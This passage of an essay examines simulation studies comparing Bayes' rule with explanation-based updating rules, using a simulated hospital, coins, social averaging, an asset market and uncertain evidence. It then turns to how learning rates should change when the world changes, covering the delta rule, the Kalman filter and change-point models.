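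Each simulation starts with 200 doctors, 50 for each of the four rules. Every doctor who uses EXPL, Good's rule or Popper's rule gets her own fixed explanation bonus, drawn at random between 0 and 0.25. Each doctor treats 100 random patients, and her score is their average probability of survival. Exact copies of the higher-scoring half of the doctors then replace the lower-scoring half. The new group treats new patients, and the process repeats for 100 generations. This method selects for good bonus values as well as good rules. Douven ran the simulation 100 times.

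No Bayesian was left at the end. Among the 20,000 doctors in the last generations, users of EXPL were the largest group, users of Popper's rule a distant second, and users of Good's rule few:

| Rule | Mean bonus at the end | Mean survival at the end |
|---|---|---|
| EXPL | 0.010 | 0.873 |
| Popper's rule | 0.227 | 0.872 |
| Good's rule | 0.117 | 0.871 |

In the first generation, users of EXPL saved fewer patients than any other group, including the Bayesians. Their average bonus was about 0.125, more than ten times the value that selection eventually favoured. In some runs they died out before the bonus could come down. When a few users with small bonuses survived, they usually took over. This matters for a hospital choosing a rule, because EXPL with a badly chosen bonus did worse than Bayes' rule, which it was supposed to improve on.

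The differences between the three surviving rules are tiny. Douven calculates that EXPL saves 14 more lives per 10,000 patients than Popper's rule and 24 more than Good's. The choice among the three accounts for 0.2% of the variation in the doctors' scores, and the typical spread between doctors using the same rule is about ten times as large as the gaps in the table, so luck must have played a large part in which rule took over a particular run. The bonus for Popper's rule ended up close to the highest value allowed, so a wider range might have improved its score. When Douven replaced the Weibull curves with Gamma distributions, another standard family, Popper's rule came first, EXPL second and Good's rule a distant third.

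The defeat of the Bayesians is more robust, since they also died out under the Gamma curves. Douven says he had expected to find settings in which they would prevail, but found none in the many variations he tried. He calls this unfortunate because such a setting might have given clues about which kinds of environment favour which rule.

He takes the result to refute the claim that everyone should always use Bayes' rule, since one counterexample would be enough. He suggests that the result arises because the explanatory rules have a bonus that can be adjusted to the environment, whereas Bayes' rule has nothing to adjust.

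### A better rule or a better threshold?

The problem with this counterexample is that a Bayesian doctor could do whatever a doctor using EXPL does. Both learn about the diagnosis only from a string of test results. Because the Bayesian's prior and likelihoods are correct, her credences match the true frequencies among patients with the same results, as in the proof about the Brier score, so she knows the real odds that a treatment is the right one. If it were a good idea to treat when a doctor using EXPL would, she could treat then, and if other times were better, she could work out which. No updating rule can do better on average than Bayesian credences combined with the best rule for when to stop testing.

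Doctors who use EXPL are more confident than the odds justify. A doctor with a bonus of 0.05 treats after twelve positive results in a row, when her credence that every test must come out positive is 0.91. Every test must in fact come out positive for 73% of patients whose first twelve results are positive. With a bonus of 0.010, the value that selection produced, she treats after nineteen positive results, when the figure is 87%. A Bayesian with a threshold of 0.86 would treat the same patient at the same point and would know the actual risk.

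Whether it is worth treating early depends on how fast the patient is getting worse. Suppose that a and b are both 2, as in Douven's illustration, that the patient's risk of death is p, and that the doctor's Bayesian credence in the leading diagnosis is q. If she treats now, the expected risk of death is

q × p ÷ 2 + (1 − q) × (1 + p) ÷ 2 = (1 + p − q) ÷ 2

One percentage point of credence thus counts exactly as much as one percentage point of risk. Waiting for more tests makes sense only if the doctor can expect her credence in the leading diagnosis to rise by more than the patient's risk will. She should therefore settle for a much lower credence when a patient is deteriorating quickly than when the patient is stable.

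A threshold of 0.9 is also very hard to reach when the possible values are only 0.1 apart. Even the evidence that most favours 0.5, an equal number of positive and negative results, is fairly likely if the value is 0.4 or 0.6. A Bayesian therefore needs at least 142 results before her credence in 0.5 can pass 0.9, but the simulated doctor gets only 100. After 50 positive and 50 negative results, her credence in 0.5 is 0.79, so she does nothing. If the patient's death curve has l = 50 and k = 1, one of the examples that Douven plots, the risk of death by then is 86%, and by the formula above treatment would cut it to 54%. The same calculation for the neighbouring values shows that no string of 100 results can take a Bayesian's credence in 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 above about 0.85, so she can never give the right treatment to patients with those values, who make up five in eleven.

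The ward as described is hard to reconcile with the survival rates in the table. Averaged over the range of death curves, an untreated patient has about a 58% chance of surviving to time 100. If five patients in eleven get no useful treatment, average survival can't be much above 81%, even if all the others live. Users of Popper's rule, with bonuses of up to 0.25, should normally get stuck in the same way, yet their patients' average survival is 87%. As with the count of tosses, the program may differ somewhat from the published description. The calculation is therefore better evidence that a fixed threshold of 0.9 can put a Bayesian at a severe disadvantage than of exactly how the Bayesians in the simulation lost.

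According to a review of Douven's later book on the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, using EXPL appears to be equivalent to using Bayes' rule with a lower threshold, and the reviewer expects simulated agents of the two kinds to perform exactly alike. This stronger version of the point about thresholds goes a little too far. Bayesian credences about a coin depend only on the number of heads and tails, whereas EXPL credences also depend on their order, because each bonus carries over into later credences. In the mint example with c = 0.05, EXPL gives the 0.8 coin a credence of 0.59 after two heads and then a tail, but 0.44 after a tail and then two heads. Bayes' rule gives 0.45 both times, so no threshold applied to the Bayesian credences could reproduce this difference.

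The difference does not count in EXPL's favour, though. The tosses are independent, so their order contains no information about the coin, and a rule that responds to it is responding to noise. If EXPL's advantage comes from making doctors act sooner, a lower threshold would achieve that without the sensitivity to order.

The same review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether EXPL has much to do with explanation in these studies. Philosophers usually say that a good explanation is simple, wide in scope, or coherent with what we already know. The eleven hypotheses about a coin are equally simple and equally wide in scope. They differ only in how well they fit the tosses, and Bayes' rule already accounts for fit through the likelihoods. If EXPL did better here, a non-Bayesian rule would still have beaten Bayes' rule, but we would learn little about whether scientists should prefer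 simple or unifying theories. Douven himself suggests testing rules built on richer accounts of explanation.

### Douven's grounds for the threshold

Douven supports his use of a threshold with research by Pauker and Kassirer and by Djulbegovic and colleagues, which found that doctors in practice follow a threshold model, treating a patient if and only if the probability of disease is above some level. He adds that the most successful version of the model ties this level to the expected utility of treatment. To justify a threshold of 0.9, he says, one may suppose that treatment has long-term adverse effects that make it worthwhile only above that probability.

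The research supports the assumption that doctors use thresholds, but not that the threshold stays at 0.9 for every patient at every time. A threshold tied to expected utility would change with the patient's condition. The supposition about adverse effects is also a problem, because the doctors' scores include only their patients' chances of survival. If there were side effects serious enough to make treatment wrong below 0.9, they should count against a doctor who treats when the true probability is 0.87, and EXPL would lose some or all of its advantage. If there are no such side effects, a doctor who aims to save lives has no reason to insist on 0.9.

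Pettigrew responds to Douven's hand-raising game by arguing that a Bayesian would not have chosen the threshold she was made to follow. This argument is stronger in the hospital simulation. The game's scoring is artificial, but in the hospital a patient can die if treatment is held back, so a Bayesian who cared about the patient would abandon the threshold.

Douven could answer that some doctors are bound by a protocol, and that evolution may have left people reluctant to act until they feel nearly certain. Somewhat inflated credences could save lives when such people make the decisions, and this seems the best case for EXPL that the simulation provides. But it relies on one error to offset another. The argument would fail once the protocol improved, and the inflated credences would do harm whenever a doctor used them for something else, such as telling a family how sure she was of the diagnosis.

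The claim that Bayes' rule has nothing to adjust also looks weaker, because a Bayesian doctor has a threshold, which Douven fixed. Selection in his simulation could act on 150 different bonuses for the explanatory rules, while all 50 Bayesians were identical. A more even contest would have started the Bayesians with a range of thresholds and let selection act on those too.

We can't deduce the result of that contest from the proofs. They show that Bayesian credences can't be beaten when used with the best stopping rule, which may vary with the time and the patient. That guarantee doesn't cover a Bayesian restricted to one well-chosen threshold for all patients. EXPL might still suit the ward better than she does, because its bonus speeds up some diagnoses more than others. If it did, EXPL would be useful as a convenient approximation to a good stopping rule, but a doctor who could work out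 the stopping rule itself wouldn't need it.

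## How much do such results depend on how the simulation is built?

When Douven replaced the Weibull curves in his simulated hospital with Gamma curves, EXPL fell from first place to second, although the Bayesians died out either way. Other simulations have changed larger features, such as how clearly the reasoners see the evidence and whether they talk to one another. Explanatory rules have won most of these too, but we can trace several of the wins to easily missed details of how the simulations were built.

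### Coins in a dim room

Bayes' rule, as described so far, assumes that the reasoner is certain of what she has observed. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey generalised it to cases where she is not. Suppose that she sees a toss in poor light and is 80% sure that the coin landed heads. Under Jeffrey conditionalization, she works out the Bayesian answer for a head and the Bayesian answer for a tail, and averages them with weights of 80% and 20%. If E1 to Em are the things that may have happened, exactly one of which did, then

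new credence in H = [new credence in E1] × P(H | E1) + … + [new credence in Em] × P(H | Em)

At the mint with three kinds of coin, clearly seeing a head raises her credence in the 0.8 coin from 0.333 to 0.533. If she is only 80% sure she saw a head, her credence rises to 0.453 (0.8 × 0.533 + 0.2 × 0.133).

In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, Trpin and Pellert (2019) built an explanatory version of Jeffrey's rule by averaging EXPL's answers, with a bonus of 0.1, instead of the Bayesian ones. They imagined a magician who picks one of the usual eleven coins and tosses it in dimmed light while two reasoners watch, one using Jeffrey's rule and the other the explanatory version. Depending on the lighting, both reasoners are 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% sure of each outcome, or their certainty varies at random from toss to toss. Trpin and Pellert simulated 1,000 sequences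 of up to 1,500 tosses for each coin and each kind of lighting, or 55,000 sequences in all.

In 49% of the sequences, the first coin in which the explanatory reasoner's credence passed 0.95 was the right one, and in 30% it was a wrong one. For the user of Jeffrey's rule the figures were 16% and 24%, and in the other 60% she never became that confident of anything. The average Brier scores differ even more:

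| Tosses | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory version | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.06 |

These are the preprint's figures; the journal later printed a one-page correction, *Corrigendum to: Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations* (2021).

Someone who ignored the tosses and kept a credence of 1/11 in each coin would score 0.91. After a thousand tosses, the user of Jeffrey's rule does worse than that, which suggests a fault in how she takes in the evidence and not just the lack of a bonus.

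Part of the problem is that she resets her credence in heads to the same figure every time. Suppose she has come to expect heads with 80% probability, and another toss looks like heads in light that leaves her 80% sure. Her credence in heads hasn't changed, so Jeffrey's rule changes nothing else, and she stops learning. With a coin that always lands heads, this happened after about fifteen tosses, and her credence in the true hypothesis stayed near 0.3. But a person who already expects heads and then seems to see it should be surer than the glimpse alone would make her. Jeffrey's rule only specifies how to update the hypotheses once she has a new credence in the evidence. The simulation, not the rule, fixed that credence at 80% on every toss.

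She could instead treat the glimpse itself as the evidence and use Bayes' rule. If the light misleads her one time in five, a coin that lands heads with probability b will look like heads with probability

0.8 × b + 0.2 × (1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.6 × b

and she can use these values as her likelihoods. At the mint, this gives the same 0.453 as Jeffrey's rule after one apparent head, but 0.568 after two, against 0.550 for Jeffrey's rule. Unlike the user of Jeffrey's rule, she never gets stuck. Trpin and Pellert did not include such a reasoner.

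Oddly, the light in the room, as described, never misleads anyone. If the coin lands tails at half brightness, both reasoners become 75% sure of tails, never of heads. The explanatory version gives its bonus to the coin that best fits the record of likelier outcomes. That record is always correct, which probably explains why the explanatory version was equally accurate however dim the light was.

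If someone who was 80% sure had been right 80% of the time, a coin that always lands heads would have appeared to land heads on 80% of tosses, and the bonus would have gone to the hypothesis that its bias was 0.8. By the formula above, the true hypothesis would be the one closest to the apparent frequency for only three of the eleven coins, those with biases of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. For the other eight, the bonus would in the long run reward a false hypothesis. The simulation therefore compares someone who takes her doubts seriously with someone who largely disregards them, in a setting where the doubts are groundless.

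A referee suggested that the explanatory version might have benefited from the equal priors. Trpin and Pellert therefore ran another 500,000 sequences in which the magician draws from 100 coins, and both reasoners know that 50 are fair, 21 have a bias of 0.4, 21 have a bias of 0.6, and there is one of each other kind. Which rule did better now depended on the number of tosses. Jeffrey's rule was more accurate after 100 tosses, with an average Brier score of 0.48 against 0.54, but less accurate after 250, with 0.39 against 0.20. The explanatory reasoner also at first became more than 95% confident of a false hypothesis in 47% of the sequences, compared with 3% for the reasoner using Jeffrey's rule.

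### Groups that average their opinions

Douven and Wenmackers (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting*, placed the reasoners in a community. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, each agent repeatedly moves to the average opinion of those whose views are close to hers. Douven and Wenmackers used a variant in which the agents also receive evidence directly from the world. The explanatory rule outperformed Bayes' rule on Brier scores as well as speed, according to a passage from the article's conclusion that De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025) quote in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*.

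A lower Brier score is consistent with the proof that no rule beats Bayes' rule on that measure, because averaging opinions is not a Bayesian way to learn from them. Suppose two people at the mint each toss the same coin once and get heads. By Bayes' rule each has a credence of 0.533 in the 0.8 coin, so their average is also 0.533. But together they have seen two heads, which justify a credence of 0.688. Averaging wastes part of the evidence, and a rule that overreacts to each toss can recover some of it.

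If both use EXPL with a bonus of 0.05, their average after two heads is 0.576. Across all outcomes of the two tosses, the mean Brier score is 0.556 for two Bayesians who average their credences, 0.550 for two EXPL users who do the same, and 0.527 for one Bayesian who knows both results. The bonus recovers about a fifth of the accuracy lost by averaging. This seems a likely explanation of what happened in Douven and Wenmackers's larger model, though an example with two people and two tosses can't establish it.

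Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, answers Douven's arguments, including those made with Wenmackers. In the mint example, a Bayesian can do better than averaging. If a colleague's credence in the 0.8 coin has risen to 0.533, the colleague must have seen a head, so the Bayesian can update on that head as if she had seen it herself. This advice is less useful to people who know their colleagues' opinions but not how they reached them. Averaging may be close to the best they can do, which would give them some reason to want an updating rule that works well with it.

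### A simulated asset market

De Pretis and colleagues wanted a test closer to real applications than coins. They took a well-known model of a stock market, by Brock and Hommes, in which traders switch among four strategies for predicting the price. Each strategy s has a number gₛ for how far it follows the trend and a number bₛ for its constant bias upwards or downwards. If xₜ is the gap between the price and the asset's fundamental value at time t, then

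xₜ₊₁ = [Σ nₛ × (gₛ × xₜ + bₛ) + random noise] ÷ R

where nₛ is the share of traders using strategy s and R is the gross return, set at 1.01. At each step, traders move towards the strategies that have recently been more profitable.

The reasoner knows everything about this market except the two numbers for one of the strategies. Each can take 17 values from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes 289 hypotheses, and she gives them equal priors. The likelihoods can't be calculated from the equations, so De Pretis and colleagues estimated them by running the model 10,000 times under each hypothesis, for 200 steps each time, and counting how often each combination of mean price and variance came up.

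They did not test EXPL itself. They saw no way to tell what bonus would suit a market, and they thought it unwarranted to reward only the best explanation when the hypotheses may differ so little in explanatory power. Instead, they made each credence proportional to a measure of how well the hypothesis explains the evidence, or to the sum of that measure and the Bayesian product of prior and likelihood. With equal priors, several of the measures turned out to give exactly the Bayesian credences. Of those that did not, the most successful was product coherence:

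P(E | H) × P(H | E)

When the priors are equal, P(H | E) is proportional to the likelihood, so a reasoner who uses this measure alone ends up with credences proportional to the likelihood squared. These are the credences she would have if she used Bayes' rule but counted the evidence twice.

De Pretis and colleagues compared the rules for five true pairs of numbers, with two sets of values for the other strategies and two metrics, making twenty comparisons. One metric was the distance of the credences from the truth, which is the square root of the Brier score. The other was the distance between the reasoner's forecasts and those of the true hypothesis. Product coherence used alone did best in fifteen comparisons and Bayes' rule in three. Product coherence had also outperformed most of its rivals in earlier tests by David Glass in a toy environment.

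The ranking varied, though. Product coherence came last in four comparisons, including all three that Bayes' rule won. For one set of background values, Bayes' rule did not beat any rival on the first metric, while for the other set it won two of the five comparisons on that metric. The rules always ranked the same hypothesis highest, and it was the true one for only one of the five pairs.

Two of the twenty comparisons are also doubtful. When both unknown numbers are 0.5, the article gives distances from the truth between 1.37 and 1.40. The distance can be at most about 1.07, because no hypothesis received a credence above 0.14 and the squared distance can't exceed 1 plus the largest credence. Without these two comparisons, product coherence won fifteen of eighteen.

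A more serious problem is the choice of evidence. For each true pair, De Pretis and colleagues gave the reasoners a single observation, the one that was likeliest if that pair was true. A rule that counts the evidence twice does well if the evidence is always typical, but it does twice the damage when the evidence is misleading. We can see the effect at the mint. These are the average Brier scores after one toss, when each kind of coin is equally common:

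| | Bayes' rule | Squared likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| The toss always falls the likelier way | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| The toss falls by chance | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The ranking reverses between the two rows, even though the coins and the rules are the same. Bayes' rule would also have to come first on the Brier score in the asset market if the simulation drew the true pair at random from all 289 and the evidence at random from the true pair. It would have to come first on the squared distance between forecasts as well, because weighting the hypotheses by their true frequencies minimises that squared distance on average. De Pretis and colleagues conclude that sweeping claims for either approach are unjustified.

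### Accepting claims from uncertain evidence

Dellsén and Trpin (2025), in *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence*, returned to coins seen in poor light, but in their simulation the light can mislead. If a reasoner is 75% sure of how a toss landed, there is a 25% chance that she is wrong. Unlike all the rules discussed so far, theirs yield accepted claims rather than credences. A reasoner concludes, for example, that the coin is fair, or that it is either fair or two-headed. Her conclusion has no Brier score, so we can't compare it directly with the output of Bayes' rule or EXPL.

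Dellsén and Trpin illustrate the rules with a person who hears a thud outside and finds her bins knocked over. The best explanation is a raccoon, but she may also have heard a car door slam, which would make a human the better explanation. She infers that a human did it if she uses all her evidence, and a raccoon if she leaves out the doubtful slam. A more cautious rule is to accept only what the best explanation implies both with and without the doubtful evidence. She then concludes that some animal, human or otherwise, knocked over the bins, and not the wind. This rule can take a lot of work, since ten doubtful observations would give her 1,024 combinations to consider.

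The simulations used three, seven or eleven possible coins, with biases spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and the reasoner saw 10, 25, 50 or 100 tosses. She treated a toss as certain if her confidence in it reached a threshold, for which Dellsén and Trpin tried five values from 0.5 to 0.9. They also tried thirteen combinations of reward and penalty. For each of the 780 resulting setups, they ran 1,000 rounds with each possible coin as the true one. A false claim received the full penalty. A true claim earned the reward multiplied by the share of false hypotheses it ruled out, so "fair or two-headed", if true, earned half the reward when there were three coins.

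With ten tosses, seven coins and equal reward and penalty, the cautious rule consistently scored best. It also scored best with eleven coins, but with three coins the bolder rules often beat it. The stakes also mattered. In an easy task with 100 tosses, three coins, a reward of 10 and no penalty, the bolder rules did as well as the cautious rule or better. In a hard task with ten tosses, eleven coins, a penalty of 10 and no reward, the cautious rule scored far higher. Scoring with a penalty and no reward is rather extreme, however, because a person who claimed only that the coin was one of the eleven would never lose a point.

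More tosses raised every rule's average score, but also made scores more variable for the rule that uses all the evidence. This is probably because misread tosses pull the apparent frequency of heads towards one half. After many tosses, someone who trusts them all will reliably judge coins near the middle of the range correctly but get many of the others wrong just as consistently.

A smaller set of coins makes the task easier, because the possible biases lie further apart. But the scoring is also partly responsible for the success of the bolder rules with three coins. Suppose that there are n coins, that the reward and the penalty are both 1, and that the two likeliest coins have probabilities q₁ and q₂. The expected score is 2q₁ − 1 for naming only the likeliest coin, and

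(q₁ + q₂) × (n − 2) ÷ (n − 1) − (1 − q₁ − q₂)

for naming both. Some rearranging shows that it is better to name both whenever q₂ is greater than q₁ ÷ (2n − 3). With three coins, the second coin must be more than a third as probable as the first. With seven it need only be more than an eleventh as probable, and with eleven a nineteenth. Dellsén and Trpin scaled the reward so that vague claims would not have an unfair advantage, which is sensible. But if they had instead halved the reward for each extra coin named, the cut-off would have been a third however many coins there were, and caution would have paid less often in the larger sets.

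They think their results suggest that there may be no universally correct rule for inferring the best explanation from uncertain evidence, as ecological rationality would predict. This seems right for the three rules they tested. For future work, they propose adding a reasoner who has credences and makes the claim with the highest expected accuracy. If she maximised the expected score, and her credences matched the true frequencies given everything she had seen, no rule could beat her on average in any of the 780 combinations. Whether the simulation has one winner or many therefore depends on which reasoners it includes.

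### The designer's choices

The choice of rival rules also matters in *Coherence-Based Belief Revision in Evolutionary Computing* (Bartoš 2026), a master's thesis supervised by Trpin. Bartoš let seven rules compete over coin tosses and scored them on speed and accuracy combined. A bonus rule like EXPL dominated in seven of ten conditions. Rules that reward coherence, meaning how well the accumulated evidence fits together, won in the other three. Neither Bayes' rule nor Popper's rule, which had come second in Douven's hospital simulation, ever survived to the end. Varying the amount of evidence, the confidence threshold and the strength of selection mostly changed how quickly the losing rules disappeared.

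A designer also has to decide how to score each outcome. In the magician's room, the user of Jeffrey's rule usually stayed undecided. Trpin and Pellert calculate that if a reasoner gains two points for becoming 95% confident of the right coin and loses two for becoming that confident of a wrong one, Jeffrey's rule wins only if staying undecided earns more than about 1.33 points. Someone answering quiz questions would hardly value indecision that highly, but a surgeon deciding whether to operate might.

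Researchers make some of these choices after seeing preliminary results. De Pretis and colleagues first let the two unknown numbers range from 0 to 1, but exploratory runs produced some wildly unrealistic prices, so they narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 0.9. That decision was reasonable and they report it, but a researcher who makes many such decisions while watching the scores can end up with an environment that suits her favourite method, perhaps without intending to.

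In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a prediction method that they had no reason to think would perform better than existing ones, and compared it with well-established competitors in a preregistered simulation study. They then showed how easily a researcher could use questionable practices to make the new method look superior. They add that statistics journals can't detect or prevent some of these practices under their current publication process.

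Selective reporting alone can make a method look better than an equally good rival. Suppose a researcher compares a new method with such a rival under twenty independent conditions, and each method is equally likely to win in each condition. The chance that the new method wins at least five times is over 99%. If she reports only five wins, readers will see the new method win every comparison, although every number is genuine. Unequal tuning can have a similar effect. If she tries fifty settings of her own method and reports the best score, but runs the rival once with its usual setting, some of the difference will be due to luck.

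### Safeguards

Pawel and colleagues recommend that researchers register their simulation protocols in advance and share their code and data, and that institutions encourage neutral comparisons. For comparisons of updating rules, the most useful safeguards seem to be these:

- Fix the protocol before the first full run, including the metric, the length of the run and the way in which the simulation produces evidence. The choice between 100 and 250 tosses then can't depend on which rule is ahead.
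- Tune all the rivals equally, including the Bayesian's threshold for acting, and score them on data that played no part in the tuning.
- Publish the results for every combination of parameters, including those where the favoured rule loses. Dellsén and Trpin discuss only selected cases in their article, but they have released the code, so that anyone can inspect the rest.
- Use test environments built by other people, preferably people with no stake in the rules. Borrowing a market model from economists is a good start, but the borrowing should extend to how the evidence is drawn.

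## How fast should beliefs change when the world changes?

In the simulations described so far, the truth stayed the same while the evidence came in. A coin kept its bias, and a patient kept the same illness. Outside simulations, what we are learning about often changes while we learn, so old evidence goes out of date. How much weight to give new evidence then depends on how the world changes, and a learning rate that is ideal in one changing world can be badly wrong in another.

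### The delta rule

Much of the research on this question concerns estimates of a quantity instead of credences in a list of hypotheses. Suppose that a baker expects to sell 100 loaves and sells 120. Her prediction error is 20 loaves. The delta rule moves her estimate by a fraction of that error, called the learning rate:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

With a learning rate of 0.2, she expects to sell 104 loaves the next day. With a rate of 0, her estimate never changes, and with a rate of 1, she expects to sell as many loaves each day as she did the day before. Some versions of the rule use separate rates for good and bad news, but here one rate covers both.

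*A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (Nassar, 2012) compares the ideal learning rates in three kinds of world. In a stable world, daily sales vary randomly around an average that never changes. The best estimate of that average is the mean of all the sales so far, and the delta rule produces this mean if the learning rate on the nth day is 1/n. If the baker sells 100, 120 and 122 loaves on her first three days, her estimate goes from 100 to 110 to 114, the mean of the three. She doesn't need to remember each day's sales. Her learning rate falls towards zero because each new day adds less to what she already knows.

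But if the town is slowly growing, sales from years ago are a poor guide to tomorrow's, so she has to keep her learning rate above zero. If a supermarket opens next door, she should immediately discard most of what she has learned.

### A drifting quantity

For slow drift, we can work out the best learning rate exactly. Suppose that demand for bread moves each day by a random amount with a mean of zero and a variance of q. Each day's sales equal demand plus random noise, and we choose the units so that the noise has a variance of 1. Let P be the variance of the error in the baker's estimate just after she updates it. By the next day demand has moved, so the variance of her error has grown to P + q. That day's sales give her a second estimate of demand, with an error variance of 1. The delta rule takes a weighted average of the two, with the learning rate K as the weight on the new sales.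 The errors are independent, so the variance of the new error is

(1 − K)² × (P + q) + K²

This is smallest when K = (P + q) ÷ (P + q + 1), and the new error variance then works out to be K itself. Once the learning rate has settled down, P therefore equals K, and we can substitute one for the other:

K = (K + q) ÷ (K + q + 1)

which simplifies to K² + qK − q = 0. The positive solution is

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) ÷ 2

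If the noise variance is not 1, q is the drift variance divided by the noise variance. Engineers call this method the Kalman filter.

With q = 0.01, the best K in the long run is about 0.095, but the baker should start with higher rates because she knows very little at first. Her ideal rates for the first four days are 1, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, almost the same as in a stable world, and they level off later. With q = 1, the best K is about 0.618. At a rate of 0.095, sales from ten days ago still carry more than a third of the weight of today's, while at 0.618 they carry almost none.

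### The right rate in the wrong world

Suppose that the baker finds the best rate for one town and then moves to the other. To work out how well any fixed rate does, we set the error variance after an update equal to the error variance after the previous one, which gives

P = [K² + (1 − K)² × q] ÷ [K × (2 − K)]

These are the resulting error variances:

| | Learning rate 0.095 | Learning rate 0.618 |
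|---|---|---|
| Slow drift (q = 0.01) | 0.095 | 0.45 |
| Fast drift (q = 1) | 4.57 | 0.62 |

The slow learner's error variance in the fast world is more than seven times what it could have been, because she is always well behind the current demand. The fast learner's error variance in the slow world is nearly five times what it could have been, because she reacts to noise.

Both of them follow Bayes' rule. If the drift, the noise and the baker's prior are all normally distributed, the Kalman filter's estimate is exactly the mean of her Bayesian credences about demand. Each learning rate is what Bayes' rule requires of someone who is right about how fast her own town changes. If she moves and keeps her old rate, she still applies Bayes' rule correctly, but with an assumption about the drift that is false in the new town.

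The ranking of the two rates is less sensitive to drift than their error variances are. If the drift variance in the new town is 0.05, the slow learner's error variance nearly triples, to 0.28, but she still does better than the fast learner. The fast learner does better only when the drift variance exceeds about 0.09, nine times the value for which the slow learner's rate was ideal. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. If we score the bakers on how well they predict the next day's sales, the unavoidable noise and drift add to everyone's error. The slow learner's error variance in the fast town is then 6.57, which is two and a half times the best possible value of 2.62 instead of seven times.

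A baker who doesn't know which town she will work in could choose a rate in between. With a rate of 0.3, her error variance is 0.19 in the slow town and 1.14 in the fast one, in each case nearly twice the best possible. With a rate of 1, she takes the latest sales as her estimate, and her error variance is exactly 1 however fast demand drifts, though this is never the best available score. The same rule, forecasting that the next value will equal the last one, has also done well for flu.

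### Sudden changes

No fixed learning rate works well in a world that is stable for long periods and then changes abruptly. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, imagine a share whose price varies by about a dollar around a mean of $10, until the mean jumps to $20. With a learning rate of 0.2, a trader's estimate is on average still more than $3 too low after five days at the new price. With a rate of 0.8, it is within 50 cents after two days, but in long stable periods its error variance is six times that of the lower rate.

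Ideally, the trader would start a new average at each jump, which statisticians call a change point. She has to infer from the prices when one has occurred. How readily she should infer one depends on the hazard rate, the probability at each step that a change point occurs. A fully Bayesian trader considers every possible date for the last change point, works out what the prices since then would lead her to expect, and weights each expectation by the probability of that date. The list of possible dates grows with every new price.

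Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating*, replaced this calculation with a delta rule whose learning rate changes from one observation to the next. The reasoner keeps one estimate and a running figure, r, for how many observations it rests on. After each new observation, she works out the probability Ω that a change point has just occurred. If one has, only the new observation is relevant, and the learning rate should be 1. If not, it should be 1 ÷ (r + 1), as in a stable world. She averages the two:

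learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω) ÷ (r + 1)

To find Ω, she applies Bayes' rule to two hypotheses, change and no change. In the experiment for which Nassar and colleagues designed the model, the observations are numbers between 0 and 300. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, which uses a version of the same model, treats every number in this range as equally likely after a change point, so that

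Ω = (H ÷ 300) ÷ [H ÷ 300 + (1 − H) × N]

Here H is the hazard rate. N is the probability density of the new number if nothing has changed, which comes from a bell curve centred on her estimate. Suppose that H is 0.04, that the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and that her estimate rests on ten observations. Her learning rate then depends on her prediction error in this way:

| Prediction error | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
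|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a change point | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Learning rate | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

She largely ignores an error of 10 but almost discards her old estimate after an error of 40. If the noise had a standard deviation of 25, an error of 40 would be unremarkable, and her learning rate would be only 0.12. In a drifting world with known noise, by contrast, the ideal rate doesn't depend on the size of the error.

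### Credences that allow for change

The hazard rate also matters for credences in rival hypotheses. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, worked out the Bayesian rule for two hypotheses when the truth may switch from one to the other. They express it in logarithms of odds, but it is easy to state in credences. Suppose that someone at the mint is tossing either a 0.2 coin or a 0.8 coin, and before each toss may swap one for the other with probability H. An observer has to allow for a swap before she uses Bayes' rule on the toss:

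prior for this toss = (1 − H) × last credence + H × (1 − last credence)

If H is 0, she accumulates evidence as usual. If H is 0.5, her prior before each toss is always 0.5, so earlier tosses have no effect on it. If H is 0.1, the prior can't go above 0.9, however many heads she has seen. After ten heads her credence in the 0.8 coin is 0.96, and two tails then bring it down to 0.28. Someone who had ruled out swaps would still be more than 99.99% sure of the 0.8 coin after the same twelve tosses.

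When swaps are possible, the order of the tosses carries information. With H at 0.1, the observer's credence in the 0.8 coin is 0.56 after two heads and then a tail, but 0.84 after a tail and then two heads. EXPL also responds to order, but it gave the 0.8 coin more credence when the heads came first.

### How close simple rules come

Wilson and colleagues doubt that the brain carries out the full Bayesian calculation for a world with change points. They approximated it with several delta rules, each with its own fixed learning rate. The reasoner averages the rules' estimates, giving more weight to the slow rules in stable periods and to the fast ones after a surprise. In one of their simulations, the mean of a noisy quantity jumped from time to time. The mean squared error was 13.9 for the full Bayesian method and 16.4 for a mixture of 18 delta rules.

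In a correction to this article, Wilson, Nassar and colleagues (2018) report that they had programmed the wrong probabilities of change into the mixture of delta rules. Fixing the mistake changed the simulations only slightly but invalidated their analysis of how many rules a reasoner needs. New calculations gave a similar answer: two delta rules do much better than one, and a third adds little.

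In that simulation, the approximation raised the squared error by less than a fifth, whereas using the wrong learning rate in the drifting worlds multiplied the error by five or seven. The two comparisons involve different worlds and measures of error, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that being roughly right about how the world changes can matter more than doing the Bayesian arithmetic exactly.

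A reasoner using the mixture still has to know the hazard rate. Even the best single learning rate depends on it in a way that is hard to guess. Wilson and colleagues found that the best learning rate rises as changes become more frequent, but falls towards zero when they come at nearly every step. The last observation is then almost no help in predicting the next, so it is best to predict the long-run average.

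### How people adjust their learning

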